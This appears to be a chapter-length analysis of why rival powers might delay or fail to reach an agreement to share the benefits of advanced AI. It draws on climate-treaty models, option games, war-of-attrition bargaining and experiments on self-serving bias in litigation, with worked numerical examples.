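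In a 2001 letter, President George W. Bush gave incomplete scientific knowledge as one reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions (quoted in Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009, *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*). Climate change seems to meet the conditions for option value. Dellink and Finus (2009) describe it as effectively irreversible and highly uncertain, with knowledge improving over time. They add that no global authority can enforce a treaty, so countries must join voluntarily.

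In 1998, the economists Na and Shin used game theory to compare negotiating a treaty before and after countries learn how much each will gain from lower emissions. If countries negotiate beforehand and all expect the same benefits, they can form a stable treaty that includes everyone. If they negotiate after learning that their benefits differ, their total payoff is lower on average.

Waiting to learn more can prevent an agreement if it reveals which countries would lose, but it can be worthwhile if it reveals whether the treaty would benefit everyone. Suppose a treaty would cost each of three countries 10, and their benefits will be 5, 15 and 25, but nobody knows which country will get which. Each expects a benefit of 15 and a net gain of 5, so all three sign. If they wait until they know, the country with a benefit of 5 would lose 5 by joining, so it refuses. Now suppose that all three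 countries will have the same benefit, either 5 or 15 with equal chance, and that the treaty costs each of them 8. Signing now gives each country an expected net gain of 2. Waiting raises that to 3.5, because they can decline to sign if the benefit turns out to be only 5.

Kolstad also finds that uncertainty makes agreement easier in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, which measures difficulty by the side payments needed to leave every country better off. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) and *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2011) add partial learning, in which countries decide whether to join an agreement, then learn more, and then choose their emissions. Partial learning produced the highest total payoff for only a small proportion of the values they tried. For most values, countries did best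 if they learned nothing before making either decision.

Finus and Pintassilgo reply that learning is harmful only under exceptional conditions, and they propose a mechanism that can reduce the harm or even reverse it. Dellink and Finus reach a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012). In their model, which includes large differences between world regions and lets countries pay one another to join, learning looks much better for cooperation. Such payments can help in the three-country example, where the treaty still has a total net gain of 15 after the countries learn their benefits. The country that gains 15 can pay 5 or slightly more to the one that would lose 5.

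That repair would probably not be available in an AI race. In the climate case, the winner pays for the other country's cooperation, which a power with a decisive lead in AI would not need. The pessimistic results about learning are therefore more relevant to news about who will win the AI race than to news about climate damage. Risk aversion strengthens the case, because the early climate models assume risk-neutral countries and so leave out the value of insurance. The models' numerical results are harder to apply to AI, because a country outside a climate treaty still benefits when others cut emissions, while the parties to a benefit-sharing agreement can exclude those who refuse to sign.

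### Signing before the parties understand the stakes

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* favours some early deals but takes seriously the worry that people would make them before they are wise enough. It distinguishes regret over an outcome from regret over a bad decision. A homeowner whose house never burns down may wish she had saved the premium, but she was still right to buy insurance. Someone who sells a future fortune cheaply because he can't imagine what to do with it has reasoned badly. The paper compares such people to children, whom the law stops from taking on debts or signing long-term employment contracts.

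Its historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. Governments have more advisers than voucher holders did, but a country with little AI expertise could make the same mistake.

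The paper suggests limiting the damage from such errors by capping how much anyone can commit, for instance at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A capped deal between two powers could still preserve much of the benefit. Suppose two powers racing for 10,000 units each pledge 10% of whatever they end up with and share the pool equally. The winner will have about 9,500 units and the loser about 500. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each power values this as highly as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for racing without a deal and 5,000 for a full even split. Powers that doubt their own wisdom therefore have good reason to sign a small agreement early, since even a small share removes the worst outcome.

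The parties could also agree to void the deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, decides that the deal was badly conceived given what they could have known at the time. But it is hard to tell poor reasoning from bad luck. A power that is about to win can always claim that it misunderstood what it was giving up, and if that claim releases it from the agreement, the loser has no insurance. The easy exit in the treaty example is safe only if it depends on something other than who is ahead, such as inspectors losing access.

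Another safeguard is to limit how long an agreement lasts. The paper describes an initial deal covering only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it ends. It cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them. The review provision arguably made the treaty feasible.

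The paper also raises a serious objection to its own proposal. If one party is stronger when the term ends, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of the insurance will be lost. Both parties know this from the start, so they may race to be in the strongest position at renegotiation, and the first agreement may then collapse. A review is less dangerous than an expiry date if the existing division continues until both sides agree to change it, because a stronger party then can't win better terms just by waiting for the deadline. (This still requires a way to stop it from breaking the agreement.)

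### How fear of being overtaken erodes the value of waiting

A party's freedom to wait also depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Economists study this with option games, models that account for both the value of waiting and the danger that a rival will move first. Tan notes that in an earlier model by Weeds, enough uncertainty can lead both competitors to hold back. But waiting is worth much less if the party that moves second loses everything.

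Tan applies this to two risk-neutral powers deciding when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each power D. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 - S)πV - (1 - π)D - I

Follower: SπV - (1 - π)D.

The expected cost of disaster is the same whether a power leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each power wants to deploy first once V exceeds I / [(1 - 2S)π], however bad the disaster would be.

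Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each power 200, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Each power then wants to lead if V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 62.5. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40, so each rushes to deploy a system even though both expect it to leave them worse off. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 112.5.

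Sharing the prize makes it safer to wait. If the follower receives 40% of the same prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 35.6 and the follower only 30.4, so neither wants to go first. The condition that Tan prints for when the suicide region exists doesn't follow from the two thresholds, but Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives one that does:

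(1 - π)D > I × S / (1 - 2S).

In the example, the region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 44%.

A power that postpones a benefit-sharing agreement to learn more keeps its options open on the agreement. But until they sign, both powers are under pressure to deploy early, and deploying an unsafe system is harder to undo than joining a treaty with limited terms. In the decisions that Arrow and Fisher studied, the cautious choice was to leave a wild area undeveloped, but in an AI race, signing may preserve the most options because it gives both sides time to learn before they deploy.

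Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one power holds back, its rival is certain to deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival instead also holds back half the time, and a mutual pause is worth zero to each, the threshold for leading rises from 12.5 to 37.5. Doubling the loss from disaster then raises it to 62.5. Shared danger can therefore encourage restraint if each side thinks the other might also hold back. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. He says that their study covers the period before a race begins, while his assumes the race is under way. He also leaves it to future research to value the option to wait, so his model explains why a power would rush but not how much waiting would have been worth.

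Overconfidence about safety increases the pressure. If each power thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, the threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to zero. Each would then deploy for any positive prize, partly to stop a rival it considers more careless from doing so. A power that believes this becomes keener to go first if it learns that a disaster would be even worse.

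Reliable monitoring could restore some of the time available for waiting. If inspections show that a rival can't deploy for another two years, the leader can spend that time on safety without fear of being overtaken. But Tan warns that the same inspections could cause a final rush to deploy, because a power that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits, which the powers would need to reach before inspections show that either is close.

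## Delay as a way to win better terms

Two governments can agree about the odds of winning an AI race, have nothing left to learn, and still go years without signing an agreement to share the benefits, because each prefers a different deal and hopes the other will give way first. The delay leaves both worse off, even if neither is wrong about anything.

### Delay as proof of strength

A government that would do well without a deal can insist on better terms than one that badly needs it, but it cannot prove that it is in this position just by saying so. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) gives the example of a seller who says that her house is worth a great deal to her. She can support this claim by waiting, because a seller who wanted a quick sale would lose too much by waiting.

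Suppose China doesn't know whether the US is strong or weak. Compared with no deal, a weak US would gain 60 units from modest terms and 80 from generous ones. A strong US has less to fear from the race, so it would gain only 10 from modest terms and 30 from generous ones. Now suppose a delay destroys a quarter of the deal's value. For a weak US, generous terms fall from 80 to 60, the same as modest terms accepted at once. For a strong US, they fall from 30 to 22.5, still more than twice the value of modest terms. If the US waits slightly longer than this, China can conclude that it is strong. Generous terms are worth an extra 20 units to either type, but the wait destroys 20 units for a weak US and only 7.5 for a strong one.

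A deal that loses 1% of its value each month will have lost a quarter of it after 29 months, while one that loses 0.1% a month will take 24 years to lose as much. Rivals that lose little by delaying a deal must therefore delay for a very long time to prove anything, and an AI race may end before then.

In Cramton's model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and at first neither makes an offer. As the silence continues, each lowers its estimate of the possible gains, because a party with more to gain would already have made an offer. Eventually the more eager side makes one, which reveals how much it wants the deal. The other side either accepts or waits longer to show that it needs a better price, then makes a counter-offer that the first side accepts. If the two can reply quickly, a buyer who refuses the seller's offer must wait until the deal has lost half its value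 to prove that it gains only half as much as the keenest buyer who might have refused. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that takes almost 14 years.

Cramton presents this as one possible form of rational bargaining, since the same model has many other equilibria. It also requires that a party cannot improve its offer until the other side replies. In some models with very short, fixed intervals between offers, the side without private information improves its offers so quickly that the delay disappears. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) lets the parties choose when to respond, and finds that delay then persists even if they could respond almost instantly.

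Waiting is less useful against a rival that can leave. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren finds that a seller can be worse off with the option to sell elsewhere. A buyer with a low valuation can no longer wait long enough to prove it, so buyers with high valuations no longer always accept the seller's offer immediately. An AI company whose rival could find other partners would likewise struggle to prove its strength by waiting.

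### The war of attrition

Waiting can win a party better terms even when the parties have no private information. In a war of attrition, each side holds out, even though delay hurts it, hoping the other concedes first. Fearon (1998) uses this contest in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* to model states that must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating.

In the simplest symmetric case, the side that concedes receives a share 1 - x of the gains and the other receives x, which is more than half. The gains lose value at a rate r, and waiting has no other cost. A party that holds out for a short time dt loses r(1 - x)dt, because its share arrives later. But if its rival concedes at a rate λ, there is a chance λdt that the rival gives way in that time, which would raise the party's share by 2x - 1. If waiting were worth more than it cost, neither side would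 ever concede. If it were worth less, both would concede at once, and then each would do better to hold out a moment longer. In a symmetric equilibrium the two amounts are therefore equal:

λ(2x - 1) = r(1 - x), so λ = r(1 - x)/(2x - 1).

Either side may concede, so agreement comes at a rate of 2λ and the expected delay is 1/(2λ). At r = 5% a year and x = 0.6, each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the expected delay is 5 years. At x = 0.9, the rate falls to 0.006 a year and the expected delay rises to 80 years.

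Because each side is always indifferent between conceding and waiting, each expects to get only 1 - x, the smaller share. If x is 0.6, each expects 0.4, so they waste 20% of the gains. If x is 0.9, each expects 0.1 and they waste 80%. The average waste equals the difference between the larger and smaller shares. More patience doesn't help, because patient parties hold out for longer and waste the same fraction. Both would do better to toss a coin for the larger share, since each would then expect 0.5.

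The same contest also has equilibria in which one side is certain to hold out, so the other concedes immediately. Agreement comes sooner, too, if going without a deal harms the parties. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth only 20% more than the worse one when both are measured against having no deal. With a discount rate of 10%, the parties agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium.

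Fearon grants that allowing only two deals, with no way to split the difference, is probably his most restrictive assumption. In standard models where both sides know everything and can propose any division, they agree at once. But leaders may need so much domestic support for each new offer that they rarely make one. With private information, a side may also refuse every compromise to show that it is strong. Fearon cites a result by Abreu and Gul that if each side is unsure what bargaining strategy the other is following, frequent offers lead to something close to a war of attrition, almost regardless of the rules for making them. An agreement on AI would also include some things that are hard to divide, such as where to build a joint laboratory or who has the final say on deployment.

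### When the window may close first

Five years could easily be longer than the early window. Suppose the window closes at a rate h of 0.5 a year, so that it lasts two years on average, and that closure leaves both sides with nothing. Each party now has two reasons to value a later deal less, so r + h replaces r in the formula for λ. The chance that agreement comes before the window closes is

2λ/(2λ + h), where λ = (r + h)(1 - x)/(2x - 1).

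This is about 81% for x = 0.6 but only 22% for x = 0.9. The table gives the chance for other windows, with r still at 5%.

| Winner's share (x) | Expected delay if the window never closes | Chance of a deal if the window lasts 20 years on average | If it lasts 2 years | If it lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 years | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 20 years | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 80 years | 33% | 22% | 20% |

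A shorter window makes both sides concede sooner, but it also leaves them less time, and the two effects nearly cancel. The chance of a deal never falls below 2(1 - x), however short the window. Convincing both governments that time is running out would hurry them without making agreement more likely. Bringing the two rival deals closer together would raise the chance of agreement far more.

In an AI race, however, the window may close because one side has won everything. Let w be the share of the gains that each side expects from closure, by its own beliefs. The rate of concession becomes

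λ = [(r + h)(1 - x) - hw]/(2x - 1).

Suppose x is 0.6 and closure gives each side a 40% chance of the whole prize, with a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Then w is 0.4, and each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year instead of 1.1. The chance of a deal falls from 81% to 29%. Once w reaches 0.44, neither side ever concedes, because each would rather wait for the gamble than accept the smaller share. If x is 0.9, concessions stop once w reaches 0.11.

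Powers can hold out for better terms without being optimistic. Two risk-neutral powers that agree on even odds each expect 0.5 from closure, so neither would concede for a share of 0.4. They could still settle a dispute over milder terms if the side that gave way received more than about 0.45. Optimism removes that possibility too, because if each power gives itself a 55% chance of winning, neither will accept even an equal split, no matter how long the other holds out.

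Risk aversion has the opposite effect. With the logarithmic utility of the earlier examples, and ignoring the cost of waiting, a power would need to be about 90% sure of winning before it preferred the gamble to conceding for 4,000 of 10,000 units, and 75% sure before it refused 1,000. Risk-averse governments are therefore more likely than companies to end a war of attrition.

### Why a long future helps enforcement and hinders agreement

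Political scientists in the 1980s argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon accepts this but points out that states must first agree on terms, and that caring about the future also gives them more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose that under a signed deal the side with the smaller share receives 0.4 a year. If it cheats, it receives 1.5 a year until the other side notices, and after that both receive nothing. (The 1.5 is illustrative.) In Fearon's model, it keeps its promise only if the time D that its rival needs to detect cheating satisfies

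r × D ≤ ln[1.5/(1.5 - 0.4)] = 0.31.

At a discount rate of 20% a year, the deal holds if inspectors can detect cheating within about 19 months, and the parties take an average of 15 months to agree. At 5%, the deal holds even if detection takes more than six years, but the parties take an average of five years to reach it. An unequal deal takes longer to reach and requires faster detection. If the smaller share is 0.1, parties with a 5% discount rate expect to wait 80 years for a deal that fails unless they can detect cheating within about 17 months.

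If neither side expects a deal to hold, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. They may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague for political reasons. Serious haggling can therefore suggest that both sides think they could enforce an agreement. Fearon finds this pattern in the Cold War. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections, American officials often used arms talks as propaganda. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to count missiles, and the main obstacle in the talks that led to the 1972 limits was which side would give way on the number and type of missiles. Better ways to verify an AI agreement might similarly replace empty talks with a long dispute over shares of the benefits.

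The parties also have more reason to hold out when an agreement will last longer. Fearon notes that states often settle quickly when they need to cooperate only for a short time, such as to support a currency, while disputes over borders can last for generations. The parties would have the strongest reason to hold out if a benefit-sharing agreement permanently divided all later gains. A limited term would lower the stakes, if the parties could avoid a race before renegotiation.

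A longer future can shorten some kinds of strategic delay. In *Persuasion and Pricing*, Eső and Wallace (2016) study a seller and a buyer who start with the same beliefs about whether an item is valuable. Either may later find proof, and each discloses it only if it helps their own side. The seller holds out for a high price while looking for proof, then settles if none turns up. With more time before the final deadline, the seller has more chances to find proof and so demands a higher price for settling early. But the longer the seller goes without producing proof, the more the buyer suspects hidden bad news and the less the buyer will pay, so they have to settle sooner. Two AI laboratories that publish only their good test results might behave like this seller, and a long race would then give them less reason to delay.

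### Lessons from budget crises

When neither side knows what waiting costs the other, a war of attrition also reveals strength. In Fearon's version, having no deal costs each side between 1 and 2 units a year, and winning is worth 1 unit a year more than conceding. A side with cost c holds out for

(1/r) × ln[c/(2(c - 1))] years.

At a discount rate r of 5%, a side with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 after 8 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 after 34. Agreement comes when the first side concedes, which by Fearon's formula takes (1 - ln 2)/r on average, or about 6 years. Fearon instead gives an expected time to agreement of about 1.08/r, or nearly 22 years, which is the average time at which the more stubborn side would have conceded. His conclusion that patience lengthens delay still holds.

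*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses the same idea to explain why countries run ruinous budget deficits for years after everyone agrees they must stop. Its best example is France after the First World War. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while Socialists wanted a tax on capital, and both voted against it. For the next 18 months parliament did nothing, while inflation rose and investors moved their money abroad. The deadlock ended in 1926, after the right had consolidated power. Poincaré's successful programme closely resembled one he had tried in 1924, and its burden fell disproportionately on workers.

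In Alesina and Drazen's model, each group concedes when what it loses by waiting another moment equals the chance that its rival concedes in that moment, multiplied by what it would then gain. The groups wait longer when the burden is shared more unequally. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) add that there would be no delay if the groups were willing to share the burden equally. There would also be no delay if each group knew how much the other loses by waiting, because the weaker group would see that it was going to lose and concede immediately.

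Alesina and colleagues tested the theory on a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to end a deficit or high inflation during a crisis, soon after an election, and when they faced little organised opposition. This fits a war of attrition, since a crisis makes waiting more harmful and an election shows which side is stronger. But the crisis result is hard to interpret, because a government without a crisis may have nothing to fix. The theory also implies that agreement should become more likely as time passes, but Hamann and Prati had earlier found no such effect among countries with high inflation. This is possibly because people had adapted, for example by linking wages to prices, which made inflation easier to live with and prolonged the dispute.

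Rivals in an AI race could prolong their dispute in the same way if they made racing safer without settling how to divide the gains. Safety measures would still be worth having, but they would reduce the pressure to concede. Losing could also be worse than it was for French workers, who paid more than their share once the right had won but still got a stable currency. If one side in an AI race consolidates its power, the other may get nothing.

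### Building up before the talks

A party that expects to negotiate later can also use the delay to improve its position. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, study two regions that set their own environmental policies now and will negotiate a treaty later. Let T be the total the parties can share under a deal, dA and dB what each would get without one, and α the fraction of the surplus that A can win in the talks. A then receives

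dA + α(T - dA - dB) = (1 - α)dA + α(T - dB).

A can therefore gain by making failure less painful for itself or more painful for B. A region with little bargaining power gains more from the first method, and it invests less in clean technology today because it negotiates as if there will be no treaty and emissions will be high. A region with a lot of bargaining power gains more from the second. It makes its own emissions expensive to cut so that it will pollute heavily if the talks fail. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. If each additional tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a region has a third motive to commit itself to pollute, because doing so pushes the other to cut back.

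As a result, pollution after the eventual treaty is higher than if the regions had agreed at the start, and in some cases higher than if they had never negotiated.

In an AI race, a power can also improve its bargaining position by acquiring computing capacity and talent. Suppose two powers will later divide 100 units. Each expects 30 without a deal, and they will split the remaining 40 equally, so each receives 50. One of them spends 8 units on data centres and on hiring researchers away from its rival. This raises its own expected payoff without a deal by 10 and lowers its rival's by 10. Its share in the talks rises to 60, a net gain of 2. If its rival does the same, both shares return to 50, and each power is left with 42 after its spending.

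When one side's gain in the race is the other's loss, the extra 10 units do not depend on α and equal what the power would have gained if it had expected no talks. The prospect of a later agreement therefore does not reduce the incentive to race, and it can create new reasons to do harm. Suppose a power could spend 3 units preparing to cut off its rival's chip supply if talks fail. The cutoff would leave the rival 10 units worse off and bring the power no benefit. Without talks, the preparation would be a waste, but with talks it raises the power's share by 5 units.

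Some of this spending is worthwhile, because data centres and researchers also produce useful things. The wasted part is what a power would not have spent had it already signed. Beccherle and Tirole suggest that if countries cannot agree on an ambitious climate treaty, they should at least limit how many pollution permits they issue for future use. AI powers could similarly agree that any later division of benefits will ignore capacity built after a certain date, though they would have to agree on the date.

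### Telling hard bargaining from honest disagreement

A government holding out for better terms may claim that it refuses only because it expects to win. A mediator could test this by asking each side in private whether it would accept an equal split, and revealing the answers only if both say yes. In the symmetric war of attrition with x at 0.6, each side expects only 0.4 from holding out, so both should accept. Two risk-neutral powers that each honestly believe they have a 70% chance of winning should refuse. A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance, since a side might also refuse because it has hidden strength or fears that the mediator will leak its answer.

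The parties' reaction to a contract whose terms depend on who wins can also help show why they are delaying. Risk-averse rivals should welcome such a contract if they disagree about the odds of winning, whereas rivals that agree about the odds would argue over its shares just as they did over the original ones.

The event that ends the delay is further evidence of its cause. Honest disagreement should fade when the parties see convincing evidence about the race. A war of attrition should end when waiting becomes more damaging or when one side turns out to be weaker than it seemed. If a government accepts terms it rejected two years earlier, and its forecast of the race has not changed, it was probably holding out.

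With a large sample of similar disputes, researchers could also compare how long they last. Some would end immediately under signalling or attrition, but none would if optimists were waiting to persuade each other. Yildiz cites work by Farber and Bazerman showing that excessive optimism could not explain the pattern of delays in certain labour negotiations. AI races will not provide such a sample, so a government's private forecasts may be the best evidence. Optimism cannot explain why a government refuses half of the gains if its own analysts put its chance of winning at 40%.

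Even private documents can be ambiguous. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes the memo as clear evidence of a war of attrition, because Dulles was willing to bear the cost of an arms race until the other side backed down. But Dulles was also predicting that the Soviets would back down first. If Soviet leaders were equally sure that the Americans would, the two governments were mutually optimistic about which could hold out longer.

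## Evidence from experiments, lawsuits and war games

A government's papers seldom show whether it refused a deal because it overrated its prospects or because it was holding out for more. In an experiment, researchers can give both sides the same facts, ask each in private what it expects, and see whether they settle. If people randomly assigned to opposite sides read the same file and still lean toward their own side, the role must be the cause, because secret information and different starting beliefs can't explain the pattern.

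### How quickly a role distorts a forecast

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the file of a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him, and no witness had seen the collision. Each student, randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant, predicted the judge's award and then negotiated with a student on the other side. On average, plaintiffs predicted $14,527 more than defendants, almost half of the judge's actual award of $30,560. The settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher than the one defendants considered fair. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. Pairs whose predictions were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

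That last result doesn't prove that optimism causes failure, since a stubborn person might both predict a high award and bargain hard. To test this, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied only when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others read the file and made their predictions first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design relies on it being easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

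The second group resembles powers that negotiate before anyone knows who will lead in AI. Neither power knows whether it will be the leader or the runner-up, so neither has an obvious reason to favour one when they discuss how much a leader owes a runner-up. The resemblance is only partial, because the US and China already know which country they are, and each reads the evidence about who will win as an interested party. Early talks should therefore reduce bias about what a leader owes more than bias about who the leader will be. If a power is already sure it will lead, early talks may not reduce its bias about what a leader owes either, because it will think of the leader's share as its own.

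A later replication weakens the result. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role from the start. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing hypotheses fit the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. The replication is better described as weak support for an effect on settlement, although they call it successful.

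The evidence for an effect on forecasts is stronger. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, reports on 391 students at two leading American law schools who argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Half of those who represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who represented the defendant and 40% of those who played judges. Students in most classes had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier, but the gap was about the same in one class that had five days to prepare.

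If the two lawyers in a case formed their predictions independently, these figures imply that both would expect to win in 40% of cases and both would expect to lose in 10%. But Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

### When the bias can be reduced

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students, whose results counted toward their grade in a negotiation class. Before negotiating, about half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses in their own case. They didn't show the list to the other side.

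| | No list | Each side lists its weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These are large effects for a few minutes' work, but they rest on nine failures in one group and one in the other. The students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, because they had read in the instructions that plaintiffs' estimates were typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that such gaps led to costly trials (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*).

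The legal fees in this experiment also allow a check on the one-shot model of optimism. Each side paid $5,000 after every failed round of bids, so a pair that never settled lost $50,000 in total. In the model, risk-neutral bargainers fail to find an acceptable settlement at the outset only if their predictions differ by more than $50,000. The average difference among the ten pairs that never settled was $41,800, so at least some of them passed up deals that both sides should have preferred by their own forecasts. By the last round they had already spent the fees, so any remaining optimism could by itself block a deal. But optimism alone does not explain all the earlier refusals, which may have come from holding out or from a sense that the offers were unfair.

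In their own experiment, Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the case to 468 students from 12 law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of the award, even among students with a strong dislike of ambiguity, who were more biased to begin with. It did not remove the bias in what the students considered fair.

Two governments could therefore agree on their odds of winning the AI race and still make incompatible demands. One might claim a larger share because its companies invented the technology, and the other because its people are poorer. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that the size of such biases about fairness strongly predicted the length of simulated strikes. Giving the negotiators background information about the dispute made the biases worse, presumably because each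 side had more facts to select from. The biases were weaker after bargaining, which is a reason to start talks before positions harden.

Simpler remedies have mostly failed. Babcock and colleagues had earlier told people about the bias, but this neither reduced it nor led to more settlements. Spamann reminded some of his students to answer as neutral observers and detected no improvement, although his sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Stark and Milyavsky report that in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), Engel and Glöckner offered participants 100 euros for an accurate prediction, and the bias remained.

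Most worryingly, practising lawyers stayed as overconfident as before when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked them to consider the weaknesses of their real cases. The researchers suggested that people with more at stake in the outcome may be harder to debias. Ministers and chief executives have far more at stake in AI than students do in a classroom exercise.

Experience may not help either. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles in which they had extensive experience were too optimistic.

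### Estimates from real lawsuits

Watanabe (2006) looked for optimism in Florida malpractice claims between 1985 and 1999 by fitting a version of the waiting-to-persuade model in which evidence about the case arrives at random. According to the estimates Yildiz reports, the average plaintiff initially put the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial at 95.7%, while the average defendant put it at 29.8%, so mutual optimism, y, was about 0.66. The estimated true frequency of plaintiffs winning at trial was 49.8%.

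Both sides overrated their chances, the plaintiffs by about 46 percentage points and the defendants by 20. One possible reason for the difference is that patients who doubt their case may never sue. Founders of AI companies select themselves in the same way, because few people start such a company expecting to lose.

The model produces an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data. (Yildiz elsewhere gives the average delay in these data as 1.7 years, or 6.8 quarters, which is closer to 6.6, so he may have reversed the two numbers.) The model also roughly matches the spread of delays and the amounts paid.

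The model's good fit shows only that optimism and learning could have caused the delays. Nobody asked the plaintiffs or defendants for their odds of winning, so Watanabe inferred their beliefs from their behaviour, assuming that his model was correct. If some defendants were delaying to win better terms, fitting a model without that motive would tend to misattribute their delay to beliefs or another factor in the model. The fit is therefore weaker evidence of optimism than the experiments, in which people stated their predictions.

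Merlo and Tang (2019) also estimated beliefs from Florida malpractice disputes. They found that beliefs varied with the severity of the injury and the doctor's qualifications, although neither had a statistically significant effect on who won in court. If these estimates are right, both sides gave weight to facts that were little help in predicting the verdict. But the study covers the same state and period as Watanabe's and also infers beliefs from behaviour, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

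Data on rejected offers are more direct but easy to misread. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 2008 study by Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 civil trials in California. In 61% of them, the plaintiff had turned down an offer better than the eventual result, losing $43,100 on average. In 24%, the defendant had turned down an offer that would have cost less than the eventual result, losing $1.14 million on average. A lawyer's years of experience made no difference.

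These are mistakes only in hindsight. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $1 million should reject an offer of $300,000 if a trial costs little, and will regret it 60% of the time. The study also covers only cases that reached trial, where stubborn parties are overrepresented. Likewise, if a country in an AI race refuses half of the gains and then loses, the loss will not show that it was wrong to refuse.

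### Arbitration and the limits of optimism

When employers and unions cannot agree on pay, an arbitrator may decide for them. The arbitrator can choose any salary in conventional arbitration, but must choose one of the parties' two offers in final-offer arbitration. Negotiators settle more often under the final-offer rule, and Yildiz cites an argument by Farber and Bazerman (1989) that optimism alone cannot explain why.

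Settlements are more common under the final-offer rule than when the arbitrator can choose any figure, although optimism should make them rarer. In an example with illustrative numbers, a union expects the arbitrator to favour a salary of $105,000 and the employer expects $95,000, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the arbitrator can choose any figure, the two sides' expectations differ by $10,000. Under the final-offer rule, she must pick the offer closer to her own view. The best offers are then about $120,000 and $80,000, and each side thinks its own has a 69% chance of being picked. The union now expects $107,500 and the employer $92,500, which widens the gap to $15,000.

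Risk aversion could account for this. The final-offer rule turns a moderate uncertainty into a gamble between $80,000 and $120,000, which cautious parties will give up some money to avoid. An AI race for a decisive lead involves a similar gamble, so the arbitration evidence is encouraging for an agreement between states that fear ruin. But in the experiment on disputed wills, winner-take-all rules reduced settlement. The comparison with arbitration is also limited because parties in arbitration can moderate their offers to improve their chances, while rivals in an AI race cannot choose how much the loser will keep.

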